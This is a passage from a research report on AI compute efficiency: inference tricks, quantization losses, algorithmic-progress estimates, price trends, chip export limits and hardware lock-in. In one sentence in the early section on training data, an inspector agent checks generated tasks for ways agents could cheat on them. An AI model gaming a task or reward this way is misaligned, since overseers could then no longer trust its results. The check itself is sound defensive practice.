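Speculative decoding has already produced part of this gain. In experiments by Iso and colleagues, it made text generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast and whole training rounds 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast, while the model's accuracy on a mathematics test improved as much per round as it did without it. Their simulations suggest that much larger models on thousands of chips could train about 2.5 times as fast. DeepSeek uses the same drafting component both to serve customers and in reinforcement learning.

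Generating training data also takes a lot of inference. To create programming tasks for V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek had one AI agent choose a software project and design a task, and another build an environment to run it in. Several more agents then attempted the task, and an inspector reviewed their work and looked for ways to cheat on the task. If the inspector found a problem, a repair agent fixed the task, which then went through the checks again. Each finished task therefore required many long agent sessions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes essentially all of the model's post-training gains to better data and training environments. DeepSeek could produce more of both because its models were cheap to run.

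Researchers can also spend the savings on longer reasoning, although this brings diminishing returns. Users can set V4.1-Flash's reasoning effort from 1 to 100. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. A setting between 60 and 80 gave most of the maximum accuracy with less than half the tokens.

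Another use for cheap tokens is running teams of agents. In a preliminary DeepSeek experiment, agents had to rebuild 172 programs from scratch. After eight hours, a team had nearly or fully succeeded in 30% of its attempts, compared with 20% for a single agent. DeepSeek gave both the same time limit but not the same number of tokens, so part of the team's advantage probably came from using more inference. Research agents could use the same approach, with some planning experiments while others write and test code.

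### Where research gets less of the saving

Customers mostly use a few finished models, but researchers compare many unfinished ones. Batching lets requests share each read of a model's parameters, but only if they go to the same model. By Epoch AI's formula, a rack takes about 1.3 seconds to answer 870 requests to one version of K2.6. If researchers split the same requests evenly among eight versions and ran the versions one after another, the rack would take about 7.4 seconds, not counting the time to load each version. Batching therefore helps exploratory research with many variants less than it helps a popular product.

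A large reinforcement learning run has thousands of attempts going at once, but its batches shrink as the short attempts finish. When only 100 of 870 attempts are still running, a rack generates about 109,000 tokens a second instead of 667,000. DeepSeek avoids much of this waste by starting new attempts as others finish. But short attempts arrive first and can dominate early training, and some attempts come partly from an older version of the model. DeepSeek therefore discards some early short attempts and ignores tokens that are too out of date.

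Caching has a similar problem when a model's parameters change. The old version computed the stored context, so strictly speaking the new version would have to process the text again. DeepSeek reuses the old context for interrupted attempts, which saves time but means the new version works from slightly outdated numbers.

Speculative decoding also needs changes for training. In a product, the draft model can learn to predict one fixed large model, but reinforcement learning changes the large model at every step. *NgramRL* (2026) adds that training already fills the chips' memory, leaving little room for a draft model. In *Fast LLM Post-training*, ordinary speculative decoding made writing only 10% faster in the worst case. Iso and colleagues found that with a model already trained to reason, proposing three tokens at a time made writing 1.53 times as fast, but proposing seven made it slower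 than using no draft.

Researchers have adapted the method with some success. *Beat the long tail* (2025) drew its drafts from the model's recent attempts and cut writing time by more than 30% with no loss in training results. *EfficientRollout* (2026) had the model draft for itself, so the drafts changed as the model did. This saved up to 24.2% of writing time and 15.6% of total time. These savings came from additional research rather than from copying what works for customers.

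Low-precision numbers can interfere with learning. If a rounded model writes the attempts and a more precise model learns from them, the training software gives some attempts the wrong weight. *FP8-RL* (2026) warns that this mismatch can destabilise training and corrects for it by comparing the two models' probabilities for each token. DeepSeek avoided part of the problem by training V4 to work with rounded expert parameters and generating its attempts with the same 4-bit parameters it uses to serve customers.

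In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chips can process many tokens at the same time, as they do when reading a prompt. Speculative decoding and keeping context between requests save nothing there. Mixture of experts and sparse attention do help, because they reduce the arithmetic. Work on generating text faster therefore speeds up reinforcement learning and AI agents much more than it speeds up pretraining.

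### Losses on hard and long tasks

Quantization can look almost harmless on standard tests. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that rounding five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters never lowered accuracy by more than 3.1 percentage points on four common tests. Quantization looks worse on harder tests. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning tasks with more general ones and also counted how many tokens each model wrote while reasoning. The table shows the results for AWQ, a widely used way of rounding finished models.

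| Model and precision | Accuracy on reasoning tests | Accuracy on general tests | Length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 4 bits | +0.7 points | −0.3 points | +8% |
| Qwen3-4B, 3 bits | −26.8 points | −3.3 points | +276% |
| Qwen3-30B, 4 bits | −0.7 points | −1.3 points | +14% |
| Qwen3-30B, 3 bits | −6.4 points | −4.3 points | +33% |

Most of these tests had only 100 questions, so differences of a point or two may be chance. The smaller model's loss at 3 bits is far too large to be chance. Its score on 30 competition mathematics problems fell from 76.7% to 20%. The rounding method also matters. GPTQ, another common method, lowered the same model's score by only 5.4 points across the reasoning tests.

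Longer reasoning can cancel the saving even when the answers are still right. Qwen3-4B can generate 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens a second with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. But Lian and colleagues found that the 4-bit version took 292 seconds to complete a reasoning test, compared with 285 for the 16-bit version, because it generated more tokens. A company that looks only at the cost per token would count this as a saving, although neither its customers nor its researchers would gain anything.

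*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found the same pattern in several other models, with the largest effects in small models and on hard tests. It suggests that the extra reasoning may itself cause some of the errors. The effect of compression also depends on the task. In *Reasoning-Aware Compression* (2026), some 4-bit versions of two small models matched or outperformed the originals at mathematics, but none reliably outperformed them on questions that require combining several facts, the skill most sensitive to compression.

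Most of this evidence comes from small models whose parameters were rounded after training. Larger models lose less, and K2.6 and the V4 models come with 4-bit parameters that their developers chose for normal use. Outsiders have no full-precision versions of those models for comparison, so they can't measure what the models lost.

V4.1-Flash, which combines nearly all of these methods, does best on familiar kinds of work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, it scored 90.6%, slightly above the 89.1% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 31.2% to Opus 5's 51.8%. DeepSeek says the remaining gap is in scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. The cost-saving methods may not be the cause, since V4.1-Flash is probably smaller than Opus 5 and did much better on the harder test than DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro, which scored 12.4%. A laboratory that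 used V4.1-Flash for research would save the most on routine programming but might still need a more expensive model for the hardest scientific work.

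## How fast is efficiency improving, and did cost pressure cause it?

By most estimates, each year developers need a few times less compute to train a model of a given quality, and customers pay five to ten times less for a given level of performance. Competition explains part of the fall in prices. Cost pressure and chip shortages also seem to have influenced which savings researchers looked for, but the evidence that these pressures sped up efficiency gains overall is weak.

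### Three measures of efficiency

People who say that AI has become more efficient may mean any of three things:

- Training compute for fixed performance is the compute it takes to train a model that reaches a given test score. A fall in this amount is algorithmic progress.
- The price of fixed performance is what a customer pays to have a model complete a test with a given score.
- Compute per token is the arithmetic a model does to read or write one token.

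These measures can change at very different rates. The price of an answer is roughly

tokens in the answer × compute per token × cost of compute × markup

Suppose a new model does a quarter as much arithmetic per token as the old one but writes three times as many tokens per answer. Its compute per token is 75% lower, but an answer costs only 25% less to produce. A price war could then make the company cut its markup and halve the price of an answer without any change in the technology. None of these figures measures how much compute was used to train the model.

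The compute and memory that DeepSeek's models use per token have fallen quickly. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, when the context is a million tokens long, V4-Pro does 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and uses 10% as much memory to store the context. For the smaller V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. The savings are smaller when the context is short. V4.1-Flash stores 1/437 as much data per token as DeepSeek's first model.

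*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known estimates that imply efficiency doubles about every 8, 6 and 7.5 months. The first is about training compute and the last is about the cost of running models, so the similar figures don't necessarily confirm one another.

### Training compute for the same performance

The best-known estimate, now mainly of historical interest, comes from a 2024 analysis of hundreds of language models by Ho and colleagues. They concluded that the training compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of two- to sixfold improvement a year, from a 2024 study. But Ho and colleagues' method assumed that all developers had equally good software at any one time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts Parker Whitfill's objection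 that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be up to nine times slower than estimated.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the efficiency gains came from. They trained small models, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most components saved less than half the compute, and the combined gain was less than tenfold. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

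Scale explains much of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. At a low level of performance, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. At a higher level, it needed 29 times less. Extending the trend to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly what a typical notable model took to train in 2023, gives these gains:

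- replacing LSTMs with early Transformers: 352-fold
- the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and training text: 3.7-fold
- everything else they counted: 2.6-fold

Together, these multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which counts each doubling equally. But the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the results extend the trend across five orders of magnitude of compute.

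If the results hold, cost pressure had little to do with the largest gains of that period. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule in 2022, before companies were competing to sell cheap tokens. The gains also depended on larger training runs. A company that never increased its compute would have gained much less from the same ideas, so spending on scale also produced some of the measured efficiency.

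Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on training data, which may matter more than model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han measured the two separately. They compared GPT-2's design with that of the much newer OLMo-2, and a 2019 collection of web pages linked from Reddit with a 2025 collection chosen partly by a program that predicts which text will improve a model. Better data produced most of the gain, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on model design was unimportant.

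Recent estimates differ mainly because they hold different things fixed. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and model size fixed, which leaves out most of the ways a developer can save compute. Epoch AI's best guess covers all training, including better data and post-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines three estimates for training with one for inference.

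| Source | What it measures | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training, with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training, 2012–2023, from known innovations | 2.1-fold |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Training and inference combined | 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, from past models | 2.8-fold |
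| Epoch AI | All training, including data and post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing capability | 60-fold |

Catching up is easier than leading, because a follower can train on a stronger model's answers and skip experiments that have failed for others. The highest figure is therefore a poor measure of how fast the leading companies are improving.

Efficiency gains have also improved small models more than the most capable ones. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. More training compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold. The data end just as reasoning models were spreading, and better training methods have probably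 mattered more at the frontier since then.

### How much of the price fall came from competition?

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run whole tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. Among the best-value models, the cost of achieving a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year.

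To separate price drops caused by better technology from those caused by thinner profit margins, the researchers looked at open-weight models on their own. Any company can run these models, so their prices should stay close to cost. Dividing the fall in price for all models by the fall for open-weight models gives a rough estimate of the effect of competition. The researchers also allowed for hardware costs, which fall by about 30% a year.

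| Yearly fall in price | Graduate-level science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total (the three multiplied) | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The 90% confidence intervals for the totals are wide (2.4 to 11.5 for science and 5.3 to 25.9 for mathematics), so the difference between the two competition figures may be due to chance. The competition row also includes only the effect of lower markups. If price wars made companies work harder on better algorithms, that effect is in the first row, where the data don't distinguish it from progress that would have happened anyway.

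Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* attributes its lower figures to counting the extra tokens that reasoning models write, covering a later period, and including many more models. It also found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of science scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

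Meanwhile, the cost of running the record-holding model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

### What chip limits did to Chinese developers

American limits on chip exports to China are the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether scarce compute leads to greater efficiency. The United States introduced them in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The limits applied to Chinese developers, who didn't choose them, but not to their American rivals. However, they test only the effect of scarcity, which is one part of commercial pressure, and not the effect of competition for customers.

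DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market that exchanges data with other chips more slowly. A large training run divides its work among thousands of chips, which must constantly share their results. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how DeepSeek made up for the slower connections by improving how it divided the work. DeepSeek also used mixture of experts, compressed the stored context, and did much of the arithmetic with low-precision numbers. It published these methods along with the model's weights.

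Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on a better chip, the H100, and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). At a rental price of $2 an hour, V3's training cost about $5.6 million. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the figure for R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025, at under $6 million. Such figures leave out experiments and failed attempts.

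*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* argues that the limits on advanced chips forced DeepSeek to innovate. It cites a RAND report that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a tenth as much to run as comparable American ones, and the paper treats this difference as a direct result of the chip shortage. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem," which supports part of the argument.

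The timing makes this hard to test. OpenAI released ChatGPT one month after the first chip limits, and *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes the two events as a double shock to Chinese developers. Comparing Chinese research before and after 2022 would therefore mix the effects of scarce chips with those of a sudden rush to build chatbots.

### Did scarcity cause the efficiency?

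Part of the efficiency may have come from distilling stronger American models, which means training on their answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) weakly concludes that distillation can make training several times more efficient across a broad range of tasks. But distillation has limits. In DeepSeek's own results, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 33.8%.

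Distillation doesn't explain all of the efficiency gains. It can help a developer reach a given score with a smaller model, but it doesn't shrink the stored context or speed up the connections between chips. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation contributed relatively little to Moonshot's K3. That model came third on one independent index of model quality, although Moonshot has far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI.

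Chinese developers also learned from published research and from seeing what was possible. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. DeepSeek knew that the approach worked before it committed its chips. Any follower has this advantage, with or without export limits. But followers still need to experiment, and MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

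The shortage may also have been milder than it looked. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Chinese companies stockpiled chips and found ways to use restricted ones through cloud services, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* raises the possibility that some used smuggled chips. The more chips these companies had, the less scarcity can explain their efficiency.

American companies may have become just as efficient without publishing how. Mertens and colleagues estimated how much performance each developer got from its training compute. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, while Microsoft, which had no trouble buying chips, was 60.5 times as efficient. Microsoft's figure is probably high largely because of its small Phi models, which learned from synthetic data. Still, if chip scarcity were the main cause of efficient training, DeepSeek should have done much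 better.

Epoch AI suggests that scarce compute might help because a company with small training runs loses less if a risky method fails, so it is freer to try one. But researchers need compute to find out whether a method works at scale, and OpenAI and Google had plenty of it when they developed the modern Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

The best evidence that chip scarcity influenced research is work that only made sense on restricted chips. DeepSeek had a much stronger reason to work around the H800's slow connections than a company with H100s did. Mixture of experts and smaller stored context are weaker evidence because they save money on any chip. Scarcity seems to have changed the direction of some Chinese research. Whether it also sped up efficiency gains is unclear, because the same researchers might have discovered even more with more chips.

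### Are incentives for efficiency still too weak?

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, argue that AI companies favour growth because it is simpler to improve a model by adding resources than by using them well. They accept that companies want to save energy, but consider this incentive indirect and insufficient. They propose a cap-and-trade system like those governments use for pollution. Companies would receive tradable allowances and could sell any they didn't need because they had served their customers with less computation. Bornstein and Bedi use DeepSeek as their main example of what stronger incentives can achieve, so their case partly depends on the uncertain claim that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient.

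Energy is only a small part of the incentive to improve efficiency. A company that halves the compute for each answer halves the cost of both chips and electricity. By Bornstein and Bedi's figures, OpenAI needs at least 120,000 H100s to answer its users, which would cost $3.6 billion, and uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $31 million a year. The chips would cost $720 million a year if they lasted five years, about 23 times as much.

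Customers also reward low prices. In *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), a software executive told Axios that businesses were turning to open-weight models because the leading ones were "too expensive", and another said the open-weight models could be up to fifty times cheaper for routine work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the model as designed to lower deployment costs. Better algorithms alone make a given level of performance about three times cheaper each year, which suggests that companies do have reason to be efficient.

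Bornstein and Bedi have a stronger case about total energy and computation. Google has cut its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold, but its total emissions have risen with use. No company pays the full cost of its pollution, so companies probably save less energy than would be best for society. Judged by capability progress, though, favouring growth may not be a distortion, since larger training runs explained most of the improvement in the best models until early 2025. A cap that helped the climate or smaller companies could therefore slow capability research.

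### Why cheaper tokens lead to higher spending

When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it, and sometimes they use so much more that they spend more in total. Economists call the extra use the rebound effect. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) compares AI with James Watt's steam engine and argues that each tenfold fall in the cost of inference expands the market more than tenfold. If a 1% fall in price raises use by ε%, a price that falls to a fraction *f* of its old level multiplies total spending by

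*f*^(1 − ε)

Spending rises if ε is greater than 1. If ε is 1.5, halving the price raises spending by 41%.

The figures for 2026 are consistent with a large rebound. Customers on OpenRouter paid 84% less per token in late November than in January. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide demand for tokens grew tenfold. If OpenRouter customers' use grew as much, they spent 60% more in total. Cheap tokens also make new uses affordable. According to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a single agent task can involve 20 to 100 rounds of work. Few customers would pay for that at 2023 prices.

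Companies' own compute bills have risen even faster. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times as much. These figures include research compute, and much of the growth would have happened without lower prices, because the models became far more useful. No one has separated the effect of lower prices from the effect of more useful models well enough to give a reliable value for ε.

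### What the rebound leaves for research

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses half for customers and half for research. Customers' payments cover 75 units and investors pay for the other 25. A new method then halves the compute per token, and competition makes the company halve its price. The table shows what happens to research before and after the company adjusts its number of chips to its income.

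| Growth in use | Compute for serving | Research compute at first | Research compute later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41-fold (ε = 0.5) | 35 | 65 | 43 |
| 2-fold (ε = 1) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2.83-fold (ε = 1.5) | 71 | 29 | 60 |

A strong rebound in demand takes chips from research at first, but the revenue it brings later pays for more chips than research lost. If the rebound is weak, the company has chips to spare immediately but earns less. In a chip shortage like that of 2026, new chips take longer to arrive, so research goes without them for longer. A company can limit this loss by rationing customers' usage, as Anthropic did, or by keeping its prices up until it has more chips.

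These figures count only chips. Each chip also does more research, because the new method reduces the compute needed for researchers' own tokens. In the third row, if inference made up half of the company's research compute and the compute saved were spread evenly over all research, the 29 units would do as much work as about 39 did before.

Researchers' own growing use of AI also offsets efficiency gains. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents is doubling about every month, so a method that halved the compute per token would offset only about one month's growth.

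## Does investment in chips tie research to the methods those chips run best?

Today's chips do matrix multiplication far faster than any other kind of calculation, which gives methods built on it a large advantage and limits which designs companies test at scale. But where researchers have tested alternatives in large models, the designs' strengths and weaknesses seem to have mattered more than the chips. Chipmakers have also adapted their chips to suit designs that earlier chips ran badly.

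### The hardware lottery

A research idea can win out over a better one because it suits existing hardware and software. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gave this effect its name. Its main example is the long delay before most researchers accepted deep neural networks, the many-layered networks behind today's AI. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the networks only began to win major competitions around 2012.

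Hooker blames much of the delay on hardware. Ordinary processors (CPUs) handled complicated instructions well, but they worked through them in sequence and exchanged data with memory through a narrow channel. Neural networks need enormous numbers of simple multiplications, which a machine can do at the same time. Graphics processors (GPUs) were designed to work this way for video games, and in the 2000s researchers began using them for neural networks. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

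Better chips don't explain the whole breakthrough, because large collections of labelled images also appeared in those years. Commerce also helped research by accident. Gamers paid for the development of GPUs, while earlier chips made for neural networks had failed for lack of customers.

Hooker worries that chips are becoming more specialised. A new chip has to stay useful for more than three years to pay for itself, so designers prefer to optimise it for models that already make money. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her argument to generative AI and points out that concentrating on what chips already do well can speed up capability progress, but can also delay a better approach that needs different hardware.

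### Why transformers suit today's chips

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns in the ordinary way takes about 2*n*³ operations but involves only 3*n*² numbers, including the answer. If *n* is 4,096, that is about 2,700 operations per number, so a chip can do a lot of arithmetic for each number it moves to or from memory. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has circuits built for matrix multiplication that do up to 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the chip's limit is 19.5 trillion, a sixteenth as much.

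If an unusual design needs a fraction *s* of a standard model's operations but runs at a fraction *u* of the speed, it takes *s*/*u* times as long to train. At 1/16 of the speed, a design that needs a quarter of the operations would still take four times as long.

The older LSTM had to go through a text one step at a time, which left much of the chip idle. The transformer avoids this problem because most of its work is large matrix multiplication, and in training it can process all the tokens of a text at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the Google paper that introduced the transformer, gave faster parallel training as one of the design's main advantages.

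Hardware probably helped the transformer spread but doesn't fully explain its success. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM by compute rather than time, and the transformer still did far better. It would probably have outperformed the LSTM even on a chip that ran both equally well.

### How DeepSeek fitted V3 to its chips

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the limits of the H800 chip shaped V3. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, eight to a machine. In practice, chips could exchange about 160 GB a second within a machine but only about 40 GB a second between machines. DeepSeek spread V3's 256 experts over eight machines, and the model chooses eight experts for each token. If it chose them at random, more than four in five tokens would need experts on at least five machines.

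To reduce traffic between machines, DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines. The system sends the token once to each machine, and the faster internal links pass it on to the right chips. This halves the traffic between machines in the worst case, but a token may miss one of its best experts if that expert is on a fifth machine.

DeepSeek also dropped an idea that worked because its chips didn't support it well. Its researchers invented LogFMT, a number format that stores logarithms, to shrink the data that chips send one another. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, the 8-bit version gave better training accuracy than standard 8-bit formats. But the chips couldn't multiply numbers in this format, and converting them could add 50–100% overhead to sending them. Such direct evidence of a hardware lottery is unusual because companies rarely publish the ideas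 they drop.

Zhao and colleagues ask chipmakers for:

- more precision when adding up the results of 8-bit multiplications
- matrix circuits that apply scale factors themselves, which Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can partly do
- built-in compression for formats such as LogFMT
- separate processors for network traffic, which took up to 20 of each H800's 132 processing units during training
- memory stacked directly on top of the processor

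Most of these changes would make future chips better at running the kind of model DeepSeek already builds. This resembles Acemoglu's models, in which an early lead attracts the investment that extends it. Support for LogFMT would instead allow a method that current chips rule out.

### Chips built for inference

In 2025 and 2026, chip companies turned their attention to inference. TechNews' *代理 AI 重塑晶片架構！「成本才是王道」，ASIC、CPU 與記憶體牆成新戰場* (2026) describes a move away from pursuing raw computing power, with custom chips, CPUs and memory as the new areas of competition. Several products reflect the change:

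- Google presented Ironwood, announced in April 2025, as the first of its own AI chips (TPUs) designed specifically for inference.
- Nvidia announced Rubin CPX in September 2025 for reading long prompts. It has cheaper, slower memory than Nvidia's main chips, because reading depends mostly on arithmetic.
- Nvidia licensed technology in December 2025 from Groq, whose chips write quickly because they keep a model's parameters in memory on the chip itself.
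- Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs so closely that they can share a model's parameters and stored context. NVIDIA says its successor, Vera Rubin, will also use a new CPU to speed up the tools that agents call.

The gains on agent work look very large. According to NVIDIA, a GB300 system produces up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as an H200 system when running DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and Vera Rubin produces up to 30 times as many as GB300. Both figures are a seller's best cases, and the second assumes that each user gets 160 tokens a second. The gap is probably smaller at lower speeds.

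Both comparisons use AgentX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis released in August 2026. It replays recorded programming sessions with contexts of up to a million tokens. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that more than 95% of the input comes from the cache. A chip needs plenty of fast memory to do well on such a test. If chipmakers compete on these scores, the way today's programming agents work will influence the hardware that researchers use for years.

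### Measuring capacity to run agents

Measuring only arithmetic speed misses much of this improvement. Nvidia's H200, for example, does arithmetic no faster than the H100 but reads its memory about 43% faster, so it can generate tokens faster when memory is the limit. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) say in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI built its Inference Performance Index because performance can improve much more than arithmetic speed does. Li explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that the index also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

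Epoch AI combined the index with estimates of chip sales to measure the world's capacity to run agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares the 4.6-fold growth in this capacity with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit arithmetic. Faster memory probably explains only part of the difference. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total memory speed was growing 4.1-fold a year and arithmetic 3.4-fold, a much smaller gap, though over a different period. Better links between chips may explain some of the rest.

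This growth shows that chips can change quickly when customers want something different. It may also strengthen the transformer's position. A transformer's biggest weakness with long texts is that it has to store and reread the context. Every improvement in memory makes that less of a problem, and so reduces the reward for developing a design that avoids it.

### State-space models and hybrids

State-space models are the best-tested alternative. Instead of storing information about every earlier token, they keep a summary of fixed size and update it as they read:

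*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the new token, *h*ₜ is the summary after reading it, *A*ₜ sets how much of the old summary to keep, and *B*ₜ sets how much of the new token to add. Each token takes the same amount of computation, no matter how many came before it.

In *Mamba* (2023), Gu and Dao reported that a state-space model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. But the model's central calculation did not use the chips' matrix-multiplication circuits. For Mamba-2 (2024), they simplified the matrix that carries the model's state from one step to the next. This let them do most of the calculation by matrix multiplication, making it two to eight times as fast. Existing chips therefore influenced the design of this alternative to transformers but did not prevent its development.

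*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., 2024), by Nvidia researchers, then tested the designs at a larger scale, training models with 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure Mamba-2 matched the transformer on many tasks but did worse on tasks that required copying from the prompt, such as finding a number in a phone book. A hybrid in which 7% of the layers used attention beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average.

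Better chips wouldn't remove the copying problem, because a fixed-size summary can't hold every detail of an arbitrarily long text. Adding a few attention layers largely removes it, and these hybrids have since spread to bigger models. Nvidia's hybrid Nemotron-H (2025) has up to 56 billion parameters, and Alibaba and Moonshot have released models that combine attention with related methods.

Hybrids have had setbacks too. MiniMax used Lightning Attention, a form of attention that needs less compute, in seven of every eight layers of its 456-billion-parameter MiniMax-01, then returned to full attention for M2 in October 2025. The company said the hybrid had shown weaknesses in multi-step reasoning that only became clear at larger scale, and that software for caching and speculative decoding was less mature for such models. The reasoning weaknesses concern the method's merit, but the software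 gap exists because years of commercial work had gone into tools for serving transformers.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a block of blanks or random tokens and fills in or corrects many of them at once over several rounds. *Beyond Moore's Law* suggests that the industry may neglect these models because they lack efficient hardware.

Diffusion models suit GPUs well, and the obstacle appears instead to be the way companies serve a mass market. Suppose a diffusion model writes 32 tokens in eight rounds, processing the whole block each time. It reads its parameters from memory eight times and processes 256 tokens. An ordinary model of the same size reads its parameters 32 times but processes only 32 tokens. The diffusion model is faster for a single user, because memory reads then limit the chip's speed. But when a company serves hundreds of users together,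 the chip has no spare arithmetic capacity, so doing eight times the arithmetic makes each answer more expensive.

Diffusion language models are fast. The start-up Inception reported in 2025 that its Mercury Coder Mini generated 1,109 tokens a second on an H100. Their quality is less certain. LLaDA (2025), which has 8 billion parameters, was competitive with Meta's Llama 3 8B. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion (2025) did about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite at programming, but scored 40.4% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 56.5% for Flash-Lite. At the end of 2025, LLaDA2.0 reached 100 billion parameters by converting an ordinary language model instead of training from scratch.

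No public test has compared diffusion models with ordinary ones at frontier scale, so how good they could become is unknown. Their limited use so far seems to reflect weaker results on some tasks and the cost of serving many users, and probably has little to do with chips.

### Designs that need irregular computation

The lock-in argument is strongest for designs that don't break down into large, regular multiplications. Hooker's example is capsule networks, which researchers developed in 2017 to recognise objects from different angles. These networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. Nobody has tested them at close to the scale of modern models, so it isn't clear whether a chip better suited to them would have made them successful or only exposed their faults sooner.

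Unstructured pruning removes a model's least useful parameters wherever they are. Hooker described it as a successful way to compress models, but said the chips of 2020 couldn't take advantage of it and predicted that chipmakers would respond. They did so in part. The A100 can run up to twice as fast if two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, but researchers have to fit their pruning to that pattern.

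Mixture of experts also suited existing chips poorly at first. When Google researchers introduced the modern version in 2017, they noted that GPUs were much better at arithmetic than at choosing between paths. The method spread anyway because it saved so much computation, and systems such as the NVL72 have since made communication between chips much faster. Ignoring other delays, Zhao and colleagues calculate that communication limits V3 to about 67 tokens a second per user on a network like DeepSeek's, but to about 1,200 on linked GB200s. So a large enough advantage can overcome a poor fit, although most of the computation in mixture of experts is still matrix multiplication, and the method had the support of Google's resources.

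### What does it cost to leave the mainstream?

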